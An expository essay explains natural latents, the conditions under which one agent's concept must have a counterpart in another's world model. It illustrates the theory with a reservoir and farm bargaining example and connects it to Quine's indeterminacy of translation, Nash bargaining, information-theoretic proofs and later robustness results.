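# Shared Concepts Between AI Agents: What They Allow in Communication, Contracts and Bargaining, and What They Leave Open

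## Two agents, two world models, one deal

Two agents share a concept when each has a variable in its model of the world that carries the same information as a variable in the other's. They may have different names for it and may have come to it by different routes. The idea matters wherever separately formed minds have to understand one another, whether they are people from different cultures, scientists working before and after a change of theory, or a person and a machine. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which one agent can be certain that its concept has a counterpart in another's model. The paper covers translation and communication, but not contracts or bargaining. Game theorists have studied bargaining since the mid-twentieth century, but their models mostly assume that the parties already understand the terms.

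In an invented example that combines the two subjects, Alice runs a reservoir and Bob runs a farm downstream. Each season is equally likely to be wet or dry, and neither of them can see directly which it is. Alice has a gauge at the dam and Bob has one on his land. Each gauge shows the wrong season 1% of the time, and their errors are independent. If Alice and Bob time the water releases to the season, they save 10 units that would otherwise be wasted, which they then have to divide.

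Alice is a Bayesian agent, so she assigns a probability to whatever she is unsure of and updates it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. When her gauge reads "wet", her probability that the season is wet rises from 50% to 99%. Her world model is the probability distribution she uses to predict what she will observe, and it gives a 49.01% chance that both gauges read wet. The two readings, X1 for hers and X2 for Bob's, are observables, which are variables that both agents can predict and check. They match in 98.02% of seasons. The season is a latent variable, or latent, which nobody observes directly but which explains why the readings usually match. In a wet season, the chance that both gauges wrongly read dry is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. The season therefore has an entropy of 1 bit before anyone reads a gauge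 and about 0.08 bits after one reading.

No real reasoner fully matches this ideal. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), called the ideal agent a limiting case that real ones approach, people more closely than bacteria. He also gave a reason not to rely too heavily on the ideal. Certain theorems in decision theory conclude that a system nobody can exploit for free money must act as an expected utility maximizer, as if it scored every outcome and chose whatever had the highest score on average. An ideal financial market offers no free money, but it has no such score. Two markets may each end up holding 150 shares of Apple and 150 of Google, yet one may trade them one for one and the other two for one, depending on which traders grew rich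 along the way. Alice and Bob avoid this problem because each has one fixed scale of value, but a farmers' cooperative in Bob's place might not avoid it.

### Same predictions, different insides

Alice and Bob can agree on every bet about the gauges even if Bob's model doesn't contain a season. He might think that the gauge at the dam shows wet or dry with equal chance and that the gauge on the farm copies it 98.02% of the time. Both models then give a probability of 49.01% to two wet readings, 49.01% to two dry ones and 0.99% to each way of disagreeing, so no run of readings, however long, would favour one model over the other. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an informal essay on the same theory, describes a wider mismatch, in which Alice takes a series of numbers for rolls of a single biased die and Bob predicts the same numbers with a large, messy neural network.

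Wentworth and Lorell call this a problem of indeterminacy and credit the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine with popularizing it. They cite his *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975), which is strictly about a different problem, the underdetermination of theory by evidence. This is the possibility that two rival theories agree on everything that anyone could observe. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, reproduces Quine's example of swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory. The new theory contradicts the old one but predicts the same observations. Quine dismissed the case as trivial because the theories differ only in wording. He was interested in the thesis that our whole theory of the world has rivals that no redefinition of terms would reconcile with it, which he called "an open question". Johannesson proves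 a version of this thesis for every consistent theory that posits infinitely many unobservable things and whose axioms a mechanical procedure could list.

The reservoir example also shows the difference between a change of wording and a real rival. If Bob's latent is Alice's season with the labels "wet" and "dry" swapped, a two-line dictionary is enough to translate between them. The copying gauge is harder, since that model has no variable for the weather apart from the readings themselves. Quine did not think such cases mattered much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he went back and forth on whether to count an unreconcilable rival as true alongside our own theory, and he never took its existence as a reason to doubt ours. Two parties to a contract can't leave the matter unresolved, because they need to know whether a term in one party's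 model has any counterpart in the other's.

Quine's more famous thesis, the indeterminacy of translation, is about what another person's words mean, and it comes closer to Alice and Bob's difficulty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out the argument. A translator hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and she writes down "rabbit". She tests the guess by pointing and asking, and she gets a yes for every rabbit and a no for an owl. A colleague who had written "undetached rabbit part" would have collected the same answers, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. She could point to the ear and then the foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the answer helps only if she has already translated "is the same as" correctly, and the native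 phrase might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

Noam Chomsky objected that the indeterminacy of translation is just the ordinary underdetermination of theory by evidence. Two physical theories can also fit the same evidence, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that once we accept a theory of nature, the facts about nature are settled within it, but two translators who accept the same theory could still hold different dictionaries. His reply depends on his view that the only facts about meaning are physical facts, which for translation are facts about what speakers do or would do. Many philosophers reject that view. Quine later described the strongest form of the thesis, in which rival translations differ over the import of whole sentences, as a conjecture.

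Quine never denied that people translate. The translator picks "rabbit" because it makes conversation go well, which is Quine's standard for successful communication. Wentworth and Lorell also begin from the fact that language works. Babies pick up a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly worked out the candidate meanings before they hear it. For a deal about water, though, smooth conversation is a weak test. Suppose Alice uses "wet" for the state of the season and Bob uses it for whatever his own gauge shows. Their talk need not reveal the difference until the gauges disagree, which happens in about 2 seasons in 100, and that is when the outcome of a contract containing the word "wet" depends on whose meaning applies. It would help to have a condition that Alice could check in her own model and that would guarantee her concept a place in Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell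 call a latent that meets such a condition a natural latent.

### What agents can have in common

Alice and Bob can share predictions, concepts, goals, or a way of choosing among deals, and sharing one does not guarantee that they share the others. Sharing predictions takes the least agreement. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the observables in question, so Alice and Bob can disagree about the price of wheat and still meet that requirement. In the copying gauge example, they could agree on every reading without both having a concept of the season.

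Concepts and goals are easy to confuse because people state their goals in terms of their concepts. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that people cared about friends, trees and pantomime long before anyone had heard of the quantum fields that make them up, so the things they cared about must have been latents in their own models. Similarly, Bob wants a good growing season but has no view on which arrangement of water molecules would amount to one. Somebody who lacks his concepts will therefore have trouble saying what he wants. But Alice could understand what he wants and be indifferent to it. The essay makes a related point that an AI system meant to learn human values would have to build its own goals on human concepts, rather than just keep a record of them.

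Suppose Alice and Bob agree about the gauges, mean the same thing by "season", and know exactly how much each values water. They may still disagree about how to divide 10 units of it. Bob thinks they should split it equally, 5 each. Alice thinks each should get a share in proportion to the most they could use. She could use all 10 and Bob only 6, so she would get 6.25 and he would get 3.75. They disagree because they have different rules for picking a deal, not because either has misunderstood the other or made a mistake about the weather, so more discussion of what their words mean would not settle it.

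### The deal in numbers

A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for an agent, as judged by that agent. At the reservoir, each usable unit of water counts as 1, so Bob's payoff from 5 units is 5, but his payoff from 7 units is 6 because his fields can't use more than 6. Payoffs also cover gambles, so Alice is indifferent between a sure 5 units and a coin toss for 10 or nothing. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) describes the classical problem as the set of payoff pairs that the possible agreements would give, together with the payoff pair for the status quo. This description goes back to John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which treated bargaining as a two-person game in which one side's gain need not be the other's loss.

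If Alice and Bob reach no deal, each gets a payoff of 0, and this pair of payoffs is the disagreement point. Alice could make both of them worse off than that by opening the gates and flooding the farm, which would lower her payoff by 1 and Bob's by 6.

| Outcome | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alice takes all 10 units | 10 | 0 |
| They take 5 units each | 5 | 5 |
| Bob takes 6 units, Alice 4 | 4 | 6 |
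| Bob takes 7 units, Alice 3 | 3 | 6 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |
| No deal, and Alice floods the farm | −1 | −6 |

When Bob takes 7 units, he has no use for one of them, and passing it to Alice would make her better off without making him worse off. A deal lies on the Pareto frontier when neither party can gain unless the other loses. At the reservoir, the frontier runs from 10 units for Alice and none for Bob to 4 for Alice and 6 for Bob, and along it every unit that one gives up goes to the other. Nash required any solution to lie on the frontier, which rules out waste but still allows every split between those two ends, including one that leaves Bob with almost nothing.

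An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, such that no party could do better by changing only its own choice. To apply the idea to bargaining, we have to specify what the parties can do. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) describes two ways to find a solution. One starts from axioms about what a solution should be like, and the other models the negotiation itself as a game in which each player makes moves. In a very simple game of the second kind, Alice and Bob each write a demand on a slip of paper. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each gets what they asked for, and otherwise there is no deal.

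Demands of 5 and 5 are an equilibrium of this game, because an agent who asked for more would lose the deal and one who asked for less would get less water. Every other pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10 is an equilibrium for the same reason, such as 9 for Alice and 1 for Bob. Demands of 10 and 10 are also an equilibrium. Both agents then get nothing, but neither can do better by changing only their own demand, because the other's demand leaves no water for them. So an equilibrium can be far from the frontier, and the game alone gives Alice and Bob no reason to expect one split over another.

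Alice would have no reason to cause the flood for its own sake. Once talks have failed, she gets 0 if she leaves the gates closed and −1 if she opens them. The threat might still change the split if Bob believed it.

Alice and Bob face four questions in order when they make a deal. First, can they mean the same thing by "wet season" when each knows the season only through their own gauge and model? If so, can they write it down in terms that still work in the 2 seasons in 100 when the gauges disagree? Third, can they agree on one split when the frontier contains many and each may favour a different rule for choosing? Finally, what reason does each have to trust that the other will do as agreed?

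## When one agent's concept must exist in the other's model

Alice cannot look inside Bob's model, but Wentworth and Lorell show that she can sometimes tell whether it contains the concept of a season by checking her own model. This requires three assumptions. The agents make the same predictions about two observables, X1 and X2. They agree on how to divide what they observe into X1 and X2. Each agent's model has a latent that accounts for everything the two observables have in common.

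Alice and Bob meet all three assumptions. Their models give the same probability to each of the four pairs of readings, and both agents treat the dam gauge as one observable and the farm gauge as the other. In Alice's model, the season explains why the gauges match, because their errors are independent. Bob's copying-gauge model has no season, but the dam reading can play the same part. Once he knows that reading, the farm reading adds no information about it. The third assumption is therefore easy for Bob to meet, since any model that predicts both readings can meet it by treating one of them as its latent.

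### Mediation and redundancy

A latent L mediates between X1 and X2 when they are independent of each other given L:

P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) × P(X2 | L)

Before Alice knows the season, a wet reading on Bob's gauge at the farm raises her probability of a wet reading on her own gauge at the dam from 50% to 98.02%. Once she knows that the season is wet, her probability is 99% whatever Bob's gauge shows. Mediation is a property of a model, so Alice can calculate whether the season in her model mediates between the two readings without first proving that the weather works that way.

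A latent can mediate and still contain far too much. The season together with the result of a coin that Alice tossed this morning also mediates, because the toss has no bearing on either gauge. The redundancy condition excludes this kind of surplus. A latent is redundant over X1 and X2 when each of them alone determines it, so that there are functions f1 and f2 with

L = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

Wentworth and Lorell's example of a redundant latent is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which somebody could work out from any one small patch of the picture. A redundant latent may contain too little. The number 7 is redundant over any observables, since nobody needs to look at anything to know it, but it doesn't explain why two gauges match. A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so it contains what the observables share and nothing else.

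The season doesn't quite qualify, since either gauge can be wrong. Wentworth and Lorell therefore measure, in bits, how far a latent falls short of each condition. For redundancy, they use the conditional entropy H(L | Xi), the average uncertainty about L that remains after seeing Xi. A latent is redundant to within r bits if H(L | X1) and H(L | X2) are both at most r.

We measure how far L is from mediating perfectly with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It is the average of log2(p/q) over outcomes drawn from the true distribution, where p is an outcome's true probability and q is its probability under the approximation. Here the approximation is P(L) × P(X1 | L) × P(X2 | L), the distribution that would hold if L mediated perfectly. With two observables, this divergence equals the conditional mutual information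 I(X1; X2 | L), the number of bits that one reading provides about the other to somebody who already knows L. A latent mediates to within m bits if this quantity is at most m.

### Why a mediator determines a redundant latent

The central result, Theorem 1 of the paper, concerns two latents over the same observables. Let B be a latent that mediates between X1 and X2, and let A be a latent that is redundant over them. Then B determines A. If the conditions hold only approximately, B nearly determines A:

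H(A | B) ≤ m + 2r

The reason is simplest in the exact case. X1 and X2 are independent given B, so B contains all the information they share. X1 and X2 each contain all of A, so B must contain A too.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams. They start from a diagram in which B points to X1 and X2, then attach a copy of A to each observable, each adding r bits of error. B now separates the two copies of A, and a variable can be independent of itself given B only if B determines its value. *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a commentary on the paper, replaces the diagrams with algebra on entropies, which shortens the proof for two observables to a few lines.

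Suppose that somebody knows B and then sees X1. Seeing X1 removes some of their uncertainty about A and leaves the rest:

H(A | B) = I(A; X1 | B) + H(A | B, X1)

The remaining uncertainty, H(A | B, X1), is at most H(A | X1), because extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average. H(A | X1) is at most r by redundancy.

To limit I(A; X1 | B), the uncertainty that X1 removes, we need mediation. A and X2 together reveal at least as much about X1 as A does alone, so

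I(A; X1 | B) ≤ I(A, X2; X1 | B) = I(X2; X1 | B) + I(A; X1 | B, X2)

Mediation limits I(X2; X1 | B) to m. I(A; X1 | B, X2) is at most H(A | X2), because X1 can't provide more information about A than is still missing once X2 is known. Redundancy limits H(A | X2) to r. Adding the three limits gives m + 2r.

The proof treats A and B as variables in a single joint distribution, although Alice's model describes only how A relates to the readings and Bob's describes only how B does. The bound is the same for every joint distribution that fits both models, because r depends only on A and the readings, and m depends only on B and the readings. For anyone who still finds the joint distribution philosophically suspect, *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* offers an alternative that replaces random variables with particular values, and entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the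 length of the shortest program that prints a given object. The derivation is almost unchanged.

A natural latent is redundant, so every other mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. It also mediates, so it determines every other redundant latent, which makes it the largest redundant latent. For example, if temperature is a natural latent over two parts of a gas, it determines any fact that each part reveals, such as whether the gas is above 20 degrees. If A and B are both natural latents over the same observables, each therefore determines the other. They are then isomorphic, meaning that they differ only in their labels, like Alice's season and the version with "wet" and "dry" swapped. In the approximate case, each leaves at most m + 2r bits of uncertainty about the other, where m is the larger of the two latents' mediation errors and r is the larger of their redundancy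 errors.

Wentworth and Lorell also suggest, without proving it, that many kinds of minds will tend to arrive at natural latents. A system that must predict some observables from others through a narrow channel has reason to keep only the smallest mediator, and a system that must cope with losing any one input has reason to rely on information that every input carries.

### Why no other latent gives the guarantee

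Suppose Alice's latent A is natural. By Theorem 1, any latent B that Bob might use to explain the gauges determines A, and Alice knows this without knowing anything else about B. Conversely, by Theorem 2 of the paper, if A mediates and Alice can be certain that A is a function of Bob's latent, whatever that latent is, then A must be natural.

The proof considers two latents that Bob is always free to use, the readings X1 and X2. Bob uses X1 in the copying-gauge model, and it mediates trivially for the reason given above. Alice's guarantee covers every latent Bob could use, so X1 alone must determine A. By the same argument, X2 alone must determine A. Together these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

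The theorem needs the assumption that A mediates. If Alice's latent were a constant, such as the number 7, it would be a function of anything in Bob's model, so her guarantee would hold, but she would learn nothing from it about the gauges.

The argument also works with errors. Suppose Alice wants at most e bits of uncertainty about A given Bob's latent, whichever latent he uses. Because Bob could use X1 or X2, H(A | X1) and H(A | X2) must each be at most e. If both are at most e and Bob's latent mediates exactly, her uncertainty is at most 2e by Theorem 1. The necessary and sufficient bounds on H(A | X1) and H(A | X2) therefore differ by no more than a factor of two.

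*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, an earlier essay, makes a similar argument about two agents who study the same spreadsheet, with a separate sample in each row and a feature in each column. Bob can use all but one of the columns as his latent, because any set of variables is independent given all but one of them. Alice's latent must then be recoverable from the other columns, whichever one he leaves out. With two columns, this is the argument of Theorem 2. With more columns, it gives a weaker form of redundancy, because a latent might be recoverable from any 999 of 1,000 columns but not from any single one. According to the essay, small differences between the agents' predictions can break the result.

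Theorem 2 is about what Alice can be sure of in the worst case. If her latent were the season together with the wind at the dam, it could still mediate, but it wouldn't be redundant, because the farm's gauge reveals nothing about that wind. Bob may track the wind too, and then he has a counterpart for her whole latent, but their agreement about the gauges gives her no reason to expect this. When the guarantee holds, Bob's latent determines Alice's, but hers need not determine his. His may contain much that hers doesn't, such as his estimate of the price of wheat.

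The theorem proves that some function turns Bob's latent into Alice's, but it doesn't identify that function. Wentworth and Lorell say the agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words stand for which natural latents.

The same reasoning applies when Alice is a scientist today and Bob is a future scientist whose theory nobody has thought of yet. If today's theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and the later theory has latents that explain all the interactions between them, then any natural latent over those parts in today's theory will have a counterpart in the later one. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as a way for scientists to check that their concepts will survive a change like the one from Newtonian gravity to general relativity. The check covers only the parts of the world that today's theory predicts correctly.

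### When a natural latent exists

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. In the exact case, redundancy requires that some fact about X1 always agrees with some fact about X2, so that f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1. Mediation requires that X1 and X2 have no other connection once we know that shared fact. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an exact natural latent exists if and only if X1 and X2 are independent given the value of such a shared fact.

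We can look for the constraint by drawing a dot for each possible value of X1 and of X2, then joining two dots whenever their values can occur together. The dots form one or more connected clusters, and either observer can always name the cluster from their own value. Suppose Alice and Bob buy gauges that never mistake the season, and each gauge also shows whether the ground beneath it is hard or soft. Wet readings at the dam occur only with wet readings on the farm, so there are two clusters, one for each season. If the ground at the dam is unrelated to the ground on the farm within a season, then the season is an exact natural latent. If the same storms soften the ground in both places, one gauge's ground reading helps predict the other's even within a season, and no exact natural latent exists.

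Information theorists studied this construction long before the term "natural latent" existed. In 1973, Péter Gács and János Körner defined the common information of two variables as the entropy of the cluster label. *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015), a cryptography paper, states that every pair of variables has a largest common variable of this kind, unique up to relabelling. Under Theorem 1, a natural latent has the same property. Banerjee (2015), in *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems based on common information*, calls a pair "perfectly resolvable" when the two variables are independent given their common variable, which is then by definition an exact natural latent.

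The exact definition is fragile. Banerjee gives an example in which two variables have 1 bit of common information, which drops to zero if there is any chance of the clusters mixing. The same happens at the reservoir, where each gauge is wrong 1% of the time. All four pairs of readings can therefore occur, so there is only one cluster and the common information is zero, yet one reading still reveals 0.86 bits of the 1 bit in the other. A theory limited to exact natural latents would therefore be no use to Alice and Bob. The approximate conditions avoid the jump because the redundancy error rises gradually from zero as the gauges get worse.

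Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting natural latents to be approximate, and they describe some intuitive cases without working out the approximation errors. One is a gas at a steady temperature in a closed container, where the observables are two well-separated chunks of the gas, each described molecule by molecule. Either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, which provides redundancy. Because the molecules move chaotically, the two chunks are nearly independent given the temperature, which provides mediation.

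The observables can also be the states of one system at two times. If a marble is sealed in one of two boxes and somebody shakes both for an hour, the marble's starting position within its box doesn't help predict its final position there, but it stays in the same box. The identity of the box is a natural latent between the marble's first and last positions. Wentworth and Lorell generalize this to Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the present one. When part of the state almost certainly persists and the rest becomes thoroughly mixed, the part that persists should be a natural latent between the beginning and the end.

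Wentworth and Lorell also describe 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias. The rolls are independent given the bias, and any 999 of them give almost the same estimate of it, which is the weaker form of redundancy from the spreadsheet argument. A single roll gives very little information about the bias, so individual rolls don't meet the definition that Theorem 1 uses. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other, which they expect to give much smaller errors.

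Even then, the exact bias can't be redundant, because it has endless decimal places and 500 rolls determine only the first one or two, so it has to be rounded. A coarser rounding is easier to recover from each half but leaves more of the connection between the halves unexplained. How close the die comes to having a natural latent depends on how well some degree of rounding satisfies both conditions.

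### What the bound amounts to in practice

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin and initially thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, to get two batches, X1 and X2. She takes the median of each batch, which amounts to noting which side came up more often. The coin's bias is the mediator B, and it mediates exactly, so m = 0. The median of the first batch is the redundant latent A.

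The first batch determines its own median, so H(A | X1) is zero. The second batch nearly determines that median too. Wentworth and Lorell added up the probabilities of every combination of head counts in the two batches and found that H(A | X2) is 0.058 bits. Their rough check gives about the same figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so Carol should be unsure of the median only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, and she then has about 1 bit of uncertainty, so her average uncertainty is roughly 0.06 bits.

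By Theorem 1 with r = 0.058, the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. We can halve this to 0.058 bits because the two r's come from separate terms in the proof, H(A | X1) and H(A | X2), and H(A | X1) is zero here.

The median isn't a natural latent. If the first batch had 900 heads, Carol should expect about 900 in the second, but if she knew only that heads came up more often, she would expect far fewer. The example therefore illustrates Theorem 1, which allows the mediator and the redundant latent to be different variables, rather than translation between two natural latents.

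In the reservoir example, the same latent must both mediate between the two gauges and be nearly determined by either one. The season mediates exactly in Alice's model, and seeing either gauge leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty about it, so r = 0.081. If Bob's latent also mediates exactly, then H(season | Bob's latent) is at most 2 × 0.081 = 0.162 bits, compared with Alice's initial uncertainty of 1 bit.

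According to Santhi and Vardy's *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound*, Martin Hellman and Josef Raviv proved in 1970 that the best guess at an unknown is wrong with a probability of at most half its conditional entropy in bits. For an unknown with two possible values, this holds because the entropy is at least 2p, where p is the probability of the less likely value, with equality when p is 0 or one half. So someone who knew Bob's latent and how it relates to Alice's season could guess the season with an error of at most about 8%.

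This is an upper bound, and the real error can be much lower. In the copying-gauge model, Bob's latent is the reading at the dam, and a guess of Alice's season based on that reading is wrong only 1% of the time. Bob therefore has a close counterpart to Alice's season, although he seemed to have none.

The ceiling rises quickly as the gauges get worse:

| Chance that each gauge is wrong | Uncertainty about the season after one reading | Most that can remain given Bob's latent | Highest possible error in guessing the season |
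|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 0.023 bits | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 0.162 bits | 8.1% |
| 5% | 0.286 bits | 0.573 bits | 28.6% |
| 11% | 0.500 bits | 1.000 bits | 50% |

If the gauges are wrong 11% of the time, the bound is useless, because Alice could match it by tossing a coin. Bob might still have a concept of the season, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

Alice can lower the ceiling on the error by grouping more measurements into each observable, as with the two halves of the die rolls. If each gauge is wrong 10% of the time, one reading leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the season, and the ceiling is 47%. With three such gauges at the dam and three on the farm, all with independent errors, treating each site's three readings as one observable reduces the uncertainty to 0.138 bits and the ceiling to about 14%.

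Alice could also ask about her own reading, which, unlike the season, she can look up. The dam's gauge determines that reading exactly, and the farm's gauge leaves 0.140 bits of uncertainty about it. The proof adds these two errors, so Bob's latent leaves at most 0.140 bits of uncertainty about the reading, and a guess based on his latent would be wrong at most about 7% of the time.

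## Where the guarantee weakens, and a theory for many concepts at once

Theorem 1 of Wentworth and Lorell allows for imperfect latents, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. Real agents learn from different records, so their predictions will agree only roughly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an essay from June 2024, describes a case in which agents make similar predictions but do not have similar natural latents.

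### When predictions differ slightly

The essay's example is a communication channel, which we can place at the reservoir. The dam sends a file of 1 million random bits, X1, down a line to the farm, and the file received is X2. If the line works, X2 is a copy of X1. If the line is dead, the receiver fills X2 with random bits of its own. Alice gives a dead line a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. Bob gives a working line the same probability.

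The KL divergence between their models is about 50 bits in either direction. Alice expects the files to match and gives each matching pair about 2⁵⁰ times the probability that Bob does. For pairs that don't match, the ratio is reversed.

In Alice's model, the sent file is a natural latent. It mediates exactly, and it is redundant to within a billionth of a bit, because it can be recovered from the received file unless the line is dead. In Bob's model, a constant is a natural latent to the same precision, because the two files have almost nothing in common. Alice's latent therefore contains 1 million bits of information about the files, while Bob's contains none.

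The difference between the latents grows with the length of the file. Each extra bit of divergence halves the errors in both latents, so a file twice as long needs only one more bit of divergence to keep them equally precise. The difference can therefore grow exponentially with the divergence, which rules out the kind of bound we hoped for.

It is debatable whether the two models were close. Fifty bits is very little next to a file of 1 million bits, but Alice would bet a quadrillion to one that the files match, and Bob would bet as much that they don't. They could settle this quickly by comparing the files bit by bit. Alice would change her mind at the first mismatch. Each matching bit would double Bob's odds that the line works, so 50 matches would bring him to even odds and 60 to about 1,000 to 1 in favour. The danger in this example is therefore mainly to agents who have to act before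 they can compare the files.

Some readers of the essay doubted that natural latents ought to survive a disagreement like this. One imagined two rival theories for predicting brain activity. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment could rightly change the concepts a neuroscientist uses, even though it contains very little information compared with a brain.

The essay discusses several repairs. One is to measure closeness in some other way, but the KL divergence fits the information theory in the rest of the proofs. Another is to suppose that there is one true distribution and that both agents look for latents that are natural over it. A third, which the essay develops furthest, is to build natural latents by a fixed recipe.

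*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* explains the recipe with three batches of 500 rolls of a biased die. To resample the first batch, we draw a bias that fits the other two batches and generate 500 new rolls with it. We do the same for the other batches. The 1,500 new rolls together are the latent. They preserve the bias, which the batches share, and replace everything else with fresh noise. For three or more observables, the essay proves that if any natural latent exists, the resampled one has errors no larger than a fixed combination of that latent's errors. The coefficients, 9 and 7, are probably larger than necessary. In a test on 24 noisy measurements of a single quantity, the redundancy error was 2.139 bits for the quantity itself and 2.131 bits for the resampled latent.

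If Alice and Bob both resample their files, their latents still differ by about 1 million bits in how much they reveal, but by only about 100 bits, on average, in what a given value of the latent implies about the files. The essay on tiny mixtures later added a general bound of this kind, but the bound grows with the number of observables, and the essay calls it mediocre.

A simpler latent does even better in this case. Let L be the shared file if the two files match, and the word "dead" if they don't. Given L, one file gives almost no further information about the other. Somebody who sees only one file knows everything about L except whether the line worked. That uncertainty is at most 1 bit for anyone, and less than a trillionth of a bit for Alice or Bob, who are each almost sure of the answer. They can therefore share L and agree on what each of its values means while disagreeing about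 how likely the values are. One reader of the essay similarly suggested that a realistic agent would keep separate latents for the two hypotheses and a probability for each.

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* considers a weighted mixture of several distributions over the same observables. It proves that a latent is approximately natural over each distribution if it is natural over the mixture and its errors don't respond to small changes in the weights. The latent's error over any one distribution is at most its error over the mixture divided by that distribution's weight, so the guarantee is weak for a distribution with a tiny weight. Bob's constant doesn't meet the second condition, because its mediation error grows by about 10,000 bits for every percentage point of probability he moves to the working line.

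### Latents that contain noise

So far we have required each observable to determine the latent, at least approximately. Latents that meet this condition are deterministic natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell began with a looser kind, stochastic natural latents. A stochastic natural latent must still mediate, but its redundancy condition requires only that X2 adds almost nothing about L once we know X1, and vice versa, so I(L; X2 | X1) and I(L; X1 | X2) must both be close to zero.

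A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave the example of a mirror fogging up and skin getting goose pimples, both depending on the temperature. Somebody who knows the temperature learns nothing more about either one by seeing the other. If both respond at the same threshold, as another reader pointed out they must, then somebody who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from the skin, but still doesn't know what the temperature is.

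The difference matters for translation. If the gauges never make mistakes, the season together with the result of Alice's coin toss is a stochastic natural latent, but Bob can't work out how the coin landed. In a March 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell could therefore guarantee only that Alice's latent is a stochastic function of Bob's, meaning that somebody who knows Bob's latent would learn nothing more about Alice's from the readings. They later complained that this left an "ugly and confusing caveat" on every result.

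They wanted to show that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too. In the exact case, we can discard the noise and keep the cluster label. For the approximate case, they offered a bounty in April 2025 and published their own proof that August. They began by replacing the latent with a fresh draw from its distribution given one observable, which makes one of the redundancy conditions exact. They then improved the latent until they could not reduce one error without increasing another. At that point, any two values of the latent that could occur with the same observation give the same predictions, so merging them adds no error. In the mirror example, merging would probably leave two values, one for temperatures at which the mirror fogs and one for those at which it doesn't.

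Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found that the replacement step was invalid. It relied on a lemma that a fresh draw of this kind preserves redundancy, and Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair it. Theorems 1 and 2 don't depend on the lemma, because they are about deterministic latents. Without the replacement step, though, restricting the theory to deterministic latents might exclude cases that the stochastic version covers. While working with Gillen on a replacement proof, Harwood noted in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that any latent computed from the two observables has redundancy errors of at most H(X2 | X1) and H(X1 | X2). At the reservoir, both bounds are 0.140 bits.

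In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, which he had produced with the help of language models and checked with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. It applies to any two observables with finitely many values. A latent's total error is the sum of its mediation error and its two redundancy errors. The proof shows that some function of the observables has a total deterministic error of at most 1,771 times the total stochastic error of any other latent.

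A factor of 1,771 is too large to be useful at the reservoir. The season has a total stochastic error of 0.119 bits, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 211 bits. A constant latent has a total error of only 0.86 bits, and the reading at the dam has a total error of 0.140 bits. Other contributors have since reduced the factor to 96, which still gives a useless bound of 11 bits. Numerical experiments suggest that the true factor is about 2, which would give 0.24 bits, and one contributor reports a proof that it is at least 1.948. The theorem's new proof also doesn't show how to find the deterministic latent.

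### Different senses and different goals

The problems so far arise even when both agents observe the same things for the same purposes. *Abstractions are not Natural* raises a more basic objection to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that a wide variety of minds will converge on the same concepts because of how the world is. It argues that minds converge mostly because they are alike. An agent with a black-and-white camera won't form a concept of blue, and a mouse has a concept of the vibrations of an approaching cat that people have never needed.

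The essay tries to isolate the effect of goals with a game on a board of 36 black and white pixels. Two agents have the same senses and memory limits. One earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the outer rim white and the inner square black. The essay predicts that the first will develop a concept of the top half and the second a concept of the rim. Without a memory limit, an agent might develop neither concept, since it could store a separate instruction for each pixel.

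Wentworth replied in the comments that agents with different senses can still converge, but the more their senses differ, the more capable they have to be. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but they came to use both concepts as their science advanced. He accepted that the hypothesis would be false if capable agents with different goals failed to converge, but he expects it to hold only for agents whose goals and surroundings call for general-purpose abilities. Weaker agents would use only some of the natural concepts. An agent could also do without them, but it would need enormous amounts of computation or data, or have to accept being wrong.

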